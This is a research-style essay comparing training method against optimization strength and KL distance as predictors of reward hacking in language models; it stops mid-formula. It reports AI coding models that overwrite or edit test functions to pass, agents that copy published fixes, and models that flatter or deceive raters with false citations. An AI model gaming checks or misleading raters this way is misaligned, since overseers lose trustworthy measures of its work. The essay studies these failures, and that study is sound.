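# Optimization strength and distance from the pretrained model as predictors of reward hacking

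## What is being predicted, and the two rival predictors

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning system scores well on a measure of success without doing what the measure's designers wanted. Developers can seldom measure what they want from a language model directly, so they train it, or select among its outputs, using an imperfect proxy such as a test suite or a learned model of human preferences. There are two rival accounts of when the proxy's flaws will lead to reward hacking. The first is that it depends on the kind of training, so reinforcement learning produces reward hacking and supervised learning does not. The second is that it depends on how strongly the proxy has been used to select among the model's behaviours and how far the model has moved from its starting point, whatever the procedure is called.

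### A coding model that overwrites its tests

*Steering RL Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment that produced reward hacking in Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with four billion parameters. Training rewarded the model for solving LeetCode programming problems. A function named run_tests() checked each solution, but a response could replace it by defining its own run_tests(). The prompt named the function but did not hint at this flaw. Before training, the model overwrote the function, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. Within about 80 to 100 updates, hacking responses outnumbered correct ones in every run. On the evaluation problems, the finished models passed their own tests while failing the real ones 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they solved the problem but still overwrote the function. The hacking rate stayed near zero in models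 trained without the flaw.

The proxy reward is the score that training or selection optimizes, here the result of whichever run_tests() is executed. The gold reward is the measure that represents the true objective in an experiment and is not used in training, here the full set of LeetCode tests. An exploit is a response or strategy that passes the scorer but fails the true objective, such as a test function that returns immediately without checking anything. Reward hacking is getting high proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true objective. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes both rewards binary. Its models solve arithmetic puzzles and can edit both the solution file and the test file, and a response counts as hacking exactly when $R_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{true}} = 0$.

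Reward hacking is messier in larger training efforts. In repository-repair tasks, an agent must fix a bug in a real codebase. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's model of that name, reports agents that downloaded the published fix and built their patch from it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) investigates agents that recover the answer from the environment, for example from version history that the developers forgot to remove. Gold rewards are also proxies, though better protected ones, and a gold reward made of additional tests would miss such patches because they can pass every test, including hidden ones.

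Overoptimization is the pattern in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reduced the cost of measuring it by replacing human judges with one large reward model (a network that scores responses). They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimized against one of those while tracking the large model's score, which served as the gold reward. The gold score rose and later fell. Many slight errors in the proxy can add up to such a curve, even without a single major exploit. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model has improved at the proxy, which is the wrong task.

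A prediction of reward hacking can have several targets. The simplest is the share of responses that hack at the end of training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the onset, defined as the first update at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. With reward models, the usual target is the gap between proxy and gold reward, or the point where gold reward peaks. A predictor may do well on one target and badly on another, since two runs can reach the same final hacking rate after very different numbers of updates.

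### The procedures under comparison

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the likelihood of responses written by people or a stronger model. The model generates nothing during training, and the loss is the negative log-probability it assigns to each next token of the supplied text. SFT doesn't use a scorer, though developers may have used one earlier to keep only demonstrations that passed a test.

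Filtered fine-tuning keeps the same loss but changes the source of the text. In the procedure described in Lambert's *Rejection Sampling*, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the developers fine-tune the starting checkpoint on the top ones. A test suite can also rank the responses. Repeating the cycle with the updated model is usually called expert iteration. Although the scorer does not appear in the loss, it determines which responses become labels.

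In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses, the scorer ranks them, and the user receives the highest-ranked one. There is no fine-tuning, so the weights don't change and the selection has to be repeated for every prompt.

Direct preference methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), IPO and SLiC, train on pairs of responses in which a human or machine judge has marked one as better. Their loss resembles a classifier's and favours the preferred response. Lambert's RLHF Book characterizes them by their lack of an explicit reward model and a reinforcement learning loop. Usually, the responses come from an earlier checkpoint or from other models, and the judge compares them before training begins.

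Policy gradient methods use the scorer throughout training. The current model writes responses, the scorer grades them, and the update weights the log-likelihood gradient of each response by its reward, or by its advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average for that prompt. The updated model then writes the next batch. Responses sampled from the current model are called on-policy data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are the common variants. The Qwen3-4B runs used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and a batch of 256. At a starting rate of 0.09%, an attempt to overwrite the tests would appear about once every four or five updates, and any attempt that was rewarded made another more likely. Policy gradient methods are not sharply separate from supervised methods, because their update rules overlap.

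### Measuring distance

Distance here usually means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, the model that serves as the starting point. It is the average log-ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference policy's, over the trained model's own outputs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

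The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose the reference policy overwrites the tests in 1 response out of 100 and the trained policy does so in 50 out of 100. If we only distinguish responses that overwrite the tests from those that don't, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.99), or 1.96 − 0.34, which is about 1.6 nats. If the trained policy overwrites the tests every time, it is ln(100), about 4.6 nats.

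The second result is an instance of a rule in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. If a policy samples from the reference policy until a response falls in a chosen set, its KL divergence from the reference policy is the negative logarithm of the set's original probability. Qwen3-4B started at 0.09%, so a policy whose responses all fall in the set would have a KL divergence of at least 7.0 nats.

The divergence depends on which policy's outputs it is averaged over. The half-and-half example gives only 0.64 nats when averaged over the reference policy's outputs, so this reverse divergence is a separate quantity. The example also understates the real divergence because it groups responses by kind. Any change in wording or length within a kind adds to the real figure, even if it has nothing to do with hacking.

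### Four measures of optimization strength

Optimization strength is the amount of selection done using the scorer. Researchers measure it in four ways, each of which misses something.

- KL divergence from the reference policy, which OpenAI's post treats as the amount of optimization done. It omits the direction of the change. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL and no reward of either kind, while a very small and well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. It also misleads across methods, which spend KL at different rates.
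- The number of updates. This omits the size of each update and the amount of data behind it. Deng and colleagues started from the same model and got markedly different hacking trajectories by changing the learning rate or the number of responses per prompt. Best-of-n sampling makes no updates at all, however large n is.
- The number of samples that the scorer compares. This suits best-of-n sampling, where the standard formula puts the KL divergence at log n − (n − 1)/n, roughly 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues use the formula as exact; Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. (A model that always gives the same answer stays at zero for any n.) A count of samples omits what happens to them afterwards. Best-of-n discards all but one, whereas a policy gradient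 run builds each batch on the effects of the last.
- The gain in proxy score, which is the quantity that the procedure directly pursues. It omits how the gain came about, by honest improvement or by exploit. It also stops moving once a pass-or-fail scorer is satisfied. Late in some of the Qwen3-4B runs, correct solutions that also overwrote the tests gave way to wrong solutions that overwrote them. Both kinds passed, so gold reward could fall with no change in the test verdict.

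Another problem with using proxy gain as a predictor is that reward hacking raises the proxy score, so proxy gain partly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict.

SFT on demonstrations can run for thousands of updates and move a model many nats from its start without a scorer comparing any outputs, so distance can be large when there is no selection at all. In that case, accounts based on distance and accounts based on selection make opposite predictions, even though people often speak of distance and selection as one thing.

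### Distance from which model

A language model usually goes through pretraining on a large body of text, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then reinforcement learning. "Distance from the pretrained model" includes the changes from every stage after pretraining. The KL figure for a reinforcement learning run normally includes only the changes from that run, because the reference policy is the checkpoint where the run began. Gao and colleagues, for instance, first fine-tuned their GPT-3 models on human demonstrations for two epochs and measured KL from there, so their KL figures exclude any change from that fine-tuning.

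Distance is measured from the later starting point, the SFT model, because of what makes a reward a proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. In learning from human feedback, the natural base policy is the SFT model, since people judged that model's responses and the reward model learned from their judgements. Distance from the SFT model therefore tracks how far the text being scored is from the text the reward model was trained on, rather than how much post-training as a whole has changed the model.

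The two distances can differ widely. Suppose a pretrained model overwrites tests in 0.1% of responses, SFT on careless demonstrations raises that to 20%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 100%. The final policy is ln(5), or about 1.6 nats, from the SFT checkpoint and ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats, from the pretrained model. The SFT checkpoint is only 0.9 nats from the pretrained model, so the two stages' distances do not sum to the total. In this way, a reinforcement learning run can appear to change the policy only a little because an earlier stage had already made the exploit common.

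The term "base model" does not always mean a model that has only been pretrained. *Steering RL Training* uses it for Qwen3-4B as released, which has a switchable thinking mode and had gone through post-training before the experiment began.

### The case for the method label

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 conference paper, describes a boat-racing agent that circles for power-ups and ignores the race, an evolved circuit that picks up radio signals from nearby computers, and universities that reject their best applicants to look selective. It calls such failures "reward hacking" when they occur in reinforcement learning, although only the boat example involves reinforcement learning.

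Wei Dai (2019) made a more careful argument in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post about AI systems that only answer questions. He wrote that supervised training is safer than reinforcement learning because reward hacking cannot happen in it, provided that only an automated system that computes the loss receives the model's output during a training episode. That system must be secure because it only measures the distance between the output and a training label. He also required that the model have no causal influence on the labels, which means keeping its output isolated until the label exists.

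The strongest version of the argument contrasts reinforcement learning with training on fixed labels. When an answer is compared with a fixed label, the best answer is the label itself, so an ingenious wrong answer gains nothing. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens any strategy that the model tries and the scorer accepts, including strategies nobody foresaw.

In the comments, alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that a physical system computes the loss, and a capable enough model might influence that computation. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, answered that gradient descent would not select for such tampering, and that the worry belongs to inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on. Wei Dai later added a note that he had changed his mind, though he still saw two differences: a supervised loss is usually simpler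 and so harder to hack, and supervised learning does not explore, so it cannot find a hack by chance.

That exchange concerned tampering with the loss. For today's language models, the condition has a more ordinary gap, since it covers how labels are produced but not what they contain. If a demonstration overwrites the tests, SFT will train the model to overwrite tests, even if the loss is perfectly secure. Filtered fine-tuning is called supervised, but it fails outright the condition that made supervision reassuring, because the model wrote the labels and an imperfect scorer chose them.

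Participants in the LessWrong thread *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level* argued for the rival view. One said that reinforcement learning covers many methods and that how tightly training constrains the solution matters more than the category, because a sparse, distant reward permits many more routes to success than imitating a large set of examples does. Another asked why a model that imitates a policy trained by reinforcement learning would be safer than the policy itself. These are arguments rather than evidence, but both suggest that the label "reinforcement learning" is a rough proxy for something else.

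### The question

With the scorer and starting model fixed, let H be the hacking outcome, S the optimization strength and M the method label. The label adds information beyond strength if P(H | S, M) differs from P(H | S), and strength adds information beyond the label if P(H | S, M) differs from P(H | M). Both can be true, and the answers may depend on which measure is used for S. The same test applies to distance, provided the reference policy is named.

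A raw comparison between models trained with reinforcement learning and models trained with SFT cannot show whether the label helps predict reward hacking once S is known, because the two groups differ in both label and selection. The relevant experiments either run different methods against the same scorer or keep the method fixed and vary the strength. If the label does help, the reason could be on-policy data, the use of a scorer throughout training, or updates that make low-scoring responses less likely as well as high-scoring ones more likely, since "reinforcement learning" covers all three. Even if the label adds nothing for someone who knows S, it may still be useful to outsiders, who often know how a developer trained a model but not how strongly it was optimized.

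## How far supervised and reinforcement learning updates are the same

### One gradient with different weights

A policy gradient method raises the expected proxy reward. Take a single prompt, let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that response. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$$

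A change in $\theta$ alters the probabilities but not the rewards. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\right]$$

In practice, training estimates this average from a batch of sampled responses. The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction that makes $y$ more likely, and SFT moves in the same direction when it trains on $y$ as a demonstration. One formula therefore covers both kinds of training:

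$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\, w(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\right]$$

Here $q$ is the source of the responses and $w(y)$ is the weight on response $y$. With a pass-or-fail scorer and a pass rate of $p$, the procedures compare as follows.

| Procedure | Source of responses | Weight on a pass | Weight on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | people or another model | 1 on everything | no scorer |
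| Filtered fine-tuning | the model at the start of the round | 1 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, raw reward | the current model | 1 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, average reward subtracted | the current model | 1 − p | −p |
| GRPO, when 1 response in 16 passes | the current model | 3.87 | −0.26 |

On the first update after sampling, filtered fine-tuning and the plain policy gradient push the model in the same direction. The step lengths differ because filtered fine-tuning averages over only the accepted responses, while the policy gradient averages over all of them. If $p$ is the pass rate, the policy gradient is $\nabla p$ and the filtered gradient is $\nabla p / p$, which is the gradient of $\log p$. At a pass rate of 1%, the filtered step is a hundred times as long, but on a single prompt a different learning rate would cancel that out. A more important difference appears after the first update, because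 filtered fine-tuning usually keeps training on the same batch, whereas a policy gradient run soon replaces it with responses from the updated model.

In expectation, the negative weights in the last two rows are no bigger a departure from supervised learning than the weights in the rows above. Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward changes the expected gradient by $-b\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)]$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. For a pass-or-fail scorer, weights of 1 and 0, 1 and −1, or 0 and −1 all give an expected gradient along $\nabla p$. But this holds only for an average over every response the model could give. A real batch has a handful of responses, so the choice of weights can decide whether training works at all.

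### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit argument that supervised and reinforcement learning updates coincide. It starts from GRPO's objective and simplifies it until it looks like supervised training. For a group of $G$ responses to a prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the advantage. It multiplies the advantage by an importance ratio, which is the updated model's probability for a token divided by the probability under the model that sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1, and a separate KL penalty discourages distance from a reference policy.

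The simplification rests on these assumptions:

- The state is the text so far, and an action appends a token. Nothing else happens between actions, so the whole response amounts to a single choice. The formal name for this setting is a contextual bandit.
- The scorer gives one pass-or-fail verdict at the end, and every token in a response gets the same advantage.
- The KL penalty can go, because earlier work found that it had little effect on performance.
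- The importance ratios stay within the clipping range, so clipping does nothing.

All passing responses to a prompt then share one positive advantage, and all failing responses share one negative advantage. Leaving out the adjustment for response length, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\left(A^{+}\sum_{i \in \text{pass}} \sum_t \rho_{i,t}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}) + A^{-}\sum_{i \in \text{fail}} \sum_t \rho_{i,t}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})\right)\right]$$

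where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio for token $t$ of response $i$, equal to 1 on the first update. The passing half is filtered fine-tuning on the model's own outputs. The failing half is not, since ordinary filtered fine-tuning ignores rejected responses. Samineni and colleagues close the gap by adding the failures to their supervised method, with equal weights on passes and failures. They also let it sample from the current model as training proceeds. One could fairly say that they have turned supervised fine-tuning into reinforcement learning rather than the other way round. For predicting reward hacking it doesn't matter which name wins, provided the updates really are alike.

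The weighted-likelihood form holds even without the first assumption, because when an agent runs code and reads the result, the environment's replies don't depend on $\theta$ and so drop out of the gradient. Omitting the KL penalty is more of a problem for studying reward hacking. The penalty is omitted because it barely affects performance, but a penalty that doesn't change accuracy might still keep a model away from an exploit.

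The experiments used small open-weight models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on Countdown arithmetic puzzles. On GSM8K the results were close. Qwen-2.5-1.5B reached 78.2% with GRPO, 76.4% with filtered fine-tuning on passes and failures, and 75.0% with fine-tuning on passes alone. Qwen3-8B scored 92.1% with GRPO and 91.5% with fine-tuning on passes and failures. The gaps were larger on Countdown, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71.4% with GRPO, 65.9% with passes and failures, and 53.6% with passes alone. A model a third of the size scored higher with passes alone (44.0%) than with GRPO (37.7%).

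Samineni and colleagues also trained on failed responses alone. This worked about as well as the other methods on GSM8K but scored zero on Countdown with both models. In expectation, making failures less likely is the same as making passes more likely. But when nearly every sampled response fails, as happened at first on Countdown, a batch of failures contains very little information about which responses should become more likely instead.

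One result fits poorly with the claim of equivalence. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 40.8% on MATH-500 before training. After training on GSM8K, which has easier problems, it scored 34.0% on MATH-500 with GRPO and 49.4% with filtered fine-tuning on passes and failures. The paper calls this 15-point difference slight, yet the two versions were within about a point of each other on GSM8K. This is a single comparison on one model, and none of these experiments measured reward hacking. Still, reward hacking concerns what a model does beyond its measured score, so equal scores on the training task are weak evidence that two methods would lead to equal hacking.

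Response length is a better example of a side effect that doesn't depend on whether a method is called reinforcement learning. GRPO divides each advantage by the length of the response, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers became much longer under GRPO, which trains on failures, and under filtered fine-tuning with failures included, but not under filtered fine-tuning on passes alone.

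### Two rounds of best-of-16

Even if two methods take the same kind of step, they can end up in different places because one takes more steps. A purely supervised example shows how much this matters. Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit in 1% of its responses, and the scorer ranks the exploit above everything else. The developers use filtered fine-tuning and keep the best of 16 responses to each prompt. Any exploit among the 16 wins, so the share of exploits among the winners is

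$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.149$$

Assume perfect fitting, meaning that the fine-tuned model reproduces the distribution of winners exactly. It now produces the exploit about 15% of the time. The developers repeat the cycle from the new model. Each new response is distributed like the best of 16 original responses, so the best of 16 new ones is distributed like the best of 256 original ones:

$$1 - (1 - 0.149)^{16} = 1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 0.924$$

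After $k$ rounds, the model cheats at a rate of $1 - 0.99^{16^k}$. This is about 15% after one round, 92% after two, and nearly 100% after three, even though every round uses the same loss, scorer and label.

Perfect fitting is a strong assumption, because real fine-tuning uses a limited number of winners and may stop before matching them or overshoot. The table adds a crude version of incomplete fitting, in which the policy after each round is an even mixture of the old policy and the winners. It also adds an exploit that starts at 0.09%, the rate at which Qwen3-4B overwrote its tests before training, although the scorer in that experiment did not rank the exploit above a correct solution.

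| Case | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fitting | 1% | 15% | 92% | about 100% |
| Half-way fitting | 1% | 8% | 41% | 70% |
| Perfect fitting, rarer exploit | 0.09% | 1.4% | 21% | 98% |

Incomplete fitting makes the exploit rate rise more slowly but doesn't change the shape of the curve. In the bottom row, the exploit rate after round 1 would look like noise in an audit.

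KL divergence and sample count give different measures of optimization strength here. By the standard best-of-n formula, the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 1.8 nats after one round and 4.5 nats after two. Direct best-of-256 selection has the same 4.5-nat ceiling, but the scorer compares 256 samples per prompt instead of the 32 needed for two rounds. Someone who predicted hacking from the sample count would therefore rate the two-round procedure as much milder, even though both procedures give the same distribution of responses under perfect fitting.

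### The text-davinci-002 episode

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was far more confident than the base model about completions that ought to be open-ended. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The post's original title, which ended in "due to RLHF", wrongly attributed this behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback. RLHF usually means training a reward model on human preferences and then optimizing against it with PPO. The attribution seemed natural because reinforcement learning is known for concentrating a policy on a few high-reward outputs.

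OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported from several credible sources. OpenAI then published a description of the method, FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The post concluded that a training method other than RLHF could also produce mode collapse.

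RLHF may still have caused the collapse indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI told a commenter on the update that the highly rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF and had already collapsed, fine-tuning on their samples merely copied the collapse. But nobody in the discussion knew how OpenAI had trained the earlier models.

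A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO against a reward model. The collapse onto 97 did not recur. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy (a more spread-out distribution) than the fine-tuned models. The suggested explanation is how far training moves the model from its starting point, rather than whether the training is called RLHF. RLHF training normally includes a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs near those of the starting model, and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

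Some commenters on the post were unpersuaded. One had found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002 in writing poetry, and argued that next-token entropy is the wrong measure. A model can have many options for each word and still end every story in the same place. In one known example, the stories all ended at a wedding party. Another commenter noted that an Anthropic paper on RLHF had suggested the KL penalty might not matter. The post also acknowledged that the GPT-4 technical report, released after the post was written, showed RLHF making a model less calibrated.

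Experienced observers mistook mode collapse for a sign of reinforcement learning in a model whose last stage of training had been supervised. The episode can't show that optimization strength predicts behaviour better than the label "supervised" or "reinforcement learning" does, because mode collapse is not reward hacking and the public did not know how much optimization either model had gone through.

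### What the label does track

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, discussed the claim that RLHF is less safe than imitation. He thought the claim was probably false for equally useful models, though he was uncertain, and he suspected that the differences were small and needed empirical study. In the comments, a discussion of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 became an argument about what counts as reinforcement learning.

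One commenter called supervised fine-tuning on highly rated outputs a type of RL. Another objected that supervised fine-tuning has no credit assignment over time, so it doesn't train a model to aim for high-reward states. The reply excluded training on expert demonstrations and limited the claim to repeatedly having the model produce outputs, rating them, and training it to imitate the best, because that process does push the model towards high reward. The objector then proposed asking separately whether a method is online, whether it assigns credit state by state, and whether it converges to a sharp optimum, instead of classifying methods as RL or not. A fourth question should be whether the method learns from failures, as GRPO does and ordinary filtered fine-tuning doesn't.

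"Online" here means training on on-policy data, which lets a run reinforce exploits that the model finds by chance. Unlike SFT on demonstrations, policy gradient methods and filtered fine-tuning are both online in this sense, although filtered fine-tuning collects fresh samples less often.

Learning from failures can matter when honest solutions rarely pass. If a problem is so hard that the model's honest attempts fail and only the exploit succeeds, GRPO directly lowers the probability of the honest attempts in the batch and raises that of the exploit. Filtered fine-tuning directly raises only the exploit's probability, and the honest attempts become less likely because probabilities must sum to one. By the baseline argument, the expected direction is the same for both methods, but updates from finite batches can take the model along different paths.

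For language models, the label is most misleading about credit assignment. In the objector's five-state example, the model has seen state 2 lead to state 3 with high reward, state 1 lead to state 4 with medium reward, and state 1 lead through state 2 to state 5 with low reward. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action in each state, soon learns to go from 1 to 2 to 3, a route the model has never taken. Plain policy gradient methods and supervised fine-tuning can't learn this route until they come across the whole of it by chance. The other commenter accepted this.

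The same thing could happen with exploits. Imagine one attempt in which a coding agent finds out how to make a test file writable and then fails the task, and another in which the file is writable from the start and the agent edits it and passes. A method with good state values could combine the two into an exploit that no attempt has yet shown. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so it would have to wait, as filtered fine-tuning would, for a single response that contained both steps. On this trait the dividing line runs through the middle of reinforcement learning, with GRPO on the same side as supervised fine-tuning. (PPO usually trains a value function as well, which puts it somewhere in between, and the objector doubted that the advantage of Q-learning would scale to complex environments.)

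Whether the model converges to a sharp optimum depends on how the scorer selects outputs. The objector noted that if every sufficiently good output goes into one bucket, the model will never learn to do better than a typical output from that bucket. Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's responses pass honestly, 1% pass by an exploit and the rest fail. Filtered fine-tuning on everything that passes, again with perfect fitting, raises the exploit's share to 1 in 21, or 4.8%. A second round changes nothing, because every response already passes. With the ranking scorer, the exploit went from 1% to 92% in two rounds. Both procedures are repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs, so the label "filtered fine-tuning" is too coarse to predict the outcome. Knowing the number of rounds is not enough either, unless one also knows whether the scorer still gives the remaining responses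 different scores.

### Room to roam

In the LessWrong thread on whether developers should use less reinforcement learning, a user called porby argued that how tightly training constrains the optimizer matters more than which category the training method belongs to. His example was a two-legged robot that must climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. If a reward guides every step, down to where the toes go, the robot will probably end up with something like a walk. If the only reward comes at the summit, any way of getting there counts, including one that might exploit a flaw in the physics simulation to launch the robot across the world. He added that with a reward that sparse and no other guidance, training would hardly ever sample a success, so the robot would learn nothing. Reinforcement learning that works in practice therefore relies on a lot of structure from elsewhere, such as a model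 that already knows a great deal about the world.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the category of reinforcement learning is still informative. In typical reinforcement learning, he argued, some outputs are better than others, but there is no ground truth for what any particular output should have been, so the system has to explore. The lack of ground truth makes the resulting system harder to predict. One can guess that a base model will continue internet text the way such text usually continues. But someone who knows how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned can say almost nothing about which move it will make, except that the move will tend to lead to a win.

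porby answered that such systems lie on a spectrum and that the rules of a game confine the search a good deal. Byrnes objected that a system can have enough structure to train successfully and still find solutions that its programmers never imagined. porby did not dispute that. By the end they disagreed less about the risk than about whether the word "RL" tells anyone much about it.

Byrnes's criteria separate training on given answers from training on a scorer's ratings, whatever the method is called. The weights in the general formula are fixed in advance only in the first case. Filtered fine-tuning meets all his criteria, since the scorer ranks outputs, nobody supplies the correct response, and the model has to find good responses by sampling. His argument is therefore a good reason to treat SFT on demonstrations differently, but not to expect policy gradient methods to hack more than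 repeated filtered fine-tuning against the same scorer.

porby's criterion also differs from distance. The space open to an optimizer depends on how many kinds of response the scorer accepts and on how likely the model is to sample them, not on how far the model has moved. A run with a loose scorer can stay close to its reference policy because it stopped early, and a run with a tight scorer can move a long way and find no exploit because there was none within reach.

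## What theory says distance can and cannot bound

A small KL divergence from the reference policy limits how often a trained policy can use an exploit, but the limit depends on how often the reference policy used it already. If the reference policy's exploit rate is $p$ and the trained policy's is $q$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

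The right-hand side is the divergence that remains when we group responses into exploits and non-exploits and ignore differences within each group. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the full divergence equals this quantity plus the average divergence within the groups, which is never negative. The two sides are equal when training multiplies the probability of every exploit by one factor and that of every other response by another.

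### The least distance an exploit rate requires

The table gives the smallest KL divergence, in nats, at which a policy can reach a given exploit rate.

| Starting rate | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 3.91 | 9.21 |
| 0.09% | 0.38 | 2.81 | 7.01 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 1.61 | 4.61 |

A policy that starts with an exploit rate of 0.01% must move at least 3.91 nats before half its responses are exploits, while one that starts at 1% must move at least 1.61. The same distance therefore allows different amounts of hacking, depending on the starting rate $p$. The difference is smaller than the gap in starting rates because the bound depends on $p$ through a logarithm. At 1.61 nats, the policy that started at 0.01% can still reach an exploit rate of about 23%, roughly half the 50% possible for the policy that started a hundred times higher.

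A low divergence from the pretrained model rules out frequent use of an exploit that was rare in that model, but a high divergence is not evidence of hacking.

The inequality also applies to whole responses. The divergence between two policies' responses is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over what the trained policy writes. Over a 1,000-token response, a divergence of 3.91 nats is about 0.004 nats per token, so a logged per-token average can look small even when half of the responses are exploits. The inequality still holds when the divergence and the exploit rates are averaged over prompts, because its right-hand side is convex.

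### Bribes and flattery

In online debates about RLHF, defenders of the KL penalty have argued that it rules out the most alarming exploits, because a language model that spontaneously threatened or bribed its raters would be far from the model it started as. Flattery would be much closer, they argue, but is also a milder problem.

The bound supports the claim about distance. If the reference policy offered a bribe in one response out of a million, a policy that did so half the time would be at least 6.2 nats away. If the reference policy flattered the rater in one response out of ten, flattering half the time would require a distance of only 0.5 nats. The assumption that nearby exploits are mild does not follow from the bound, because the bound takes into account an exploit's starting probability but not its consequences.

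Critics reply that bribes and threats are poor ways to get high ratings, and that deceiving raters works better. A model can repeat a falsehood that the raters believe, or give detailed citations that they don't have time to check. Such responses are probably already common among the outputs of a model pretrained on internet text, in which case a KL penalty does little to prevent them. They are also hard to detect, because they score well in any experiment that uses the same raters' judgements as its gold reward.

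### How much distance best-of-n sampling uses

To derive the standard best-of-n formula, rank all possible responses by proxy reward and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be a response's position in the ranking. The reference policy's responses are spread evenly over $u$. The best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

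The last step uses the fact that $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$.

The derivation treats the ranking as continuous, which requires every response to be very improbable. Otherwise the formula is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so it is nearly exact when $n^2\delta$ is far below 1. Essays and long programs easily meet that condition at ordinary values of $n$, but short answers may not. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and the scorer rates one higher. The true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and keeps growing with $n$.

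A pass-or-fail scorer creates a similar gap even when the responses are long. If 21% of responses pass and ties are broken at random, best-of-n can at most make every response pass, which corresponds to a distance of $\ln(1/0.21)$, or 1.56 nats. At $n = 1{,}000$, the formula would overstate this distance almost fourfold.

Best-of-n sampling also shows that a procedure can move much further than the exploit-rate bound requires. Suppose exploits outrank everything else and the scorer also ranks the other responses. From a starting exploit rate of 1%, best-of-n reaches 50% at $n = 69$, with a divergence of 3.2 nats. From 0.01%, it needs $n$ of about 6,900 and 7.8 nats. Both divergences are about twice the minimum needed to reach 50%. The extra distance comes from favouring higher-ranked responses among both exploits and non-exploits, which is one reason comparing KL figures across methods is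 misleading.

### How far the average reward can move

Distance also limits changes in average reward. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give the limit

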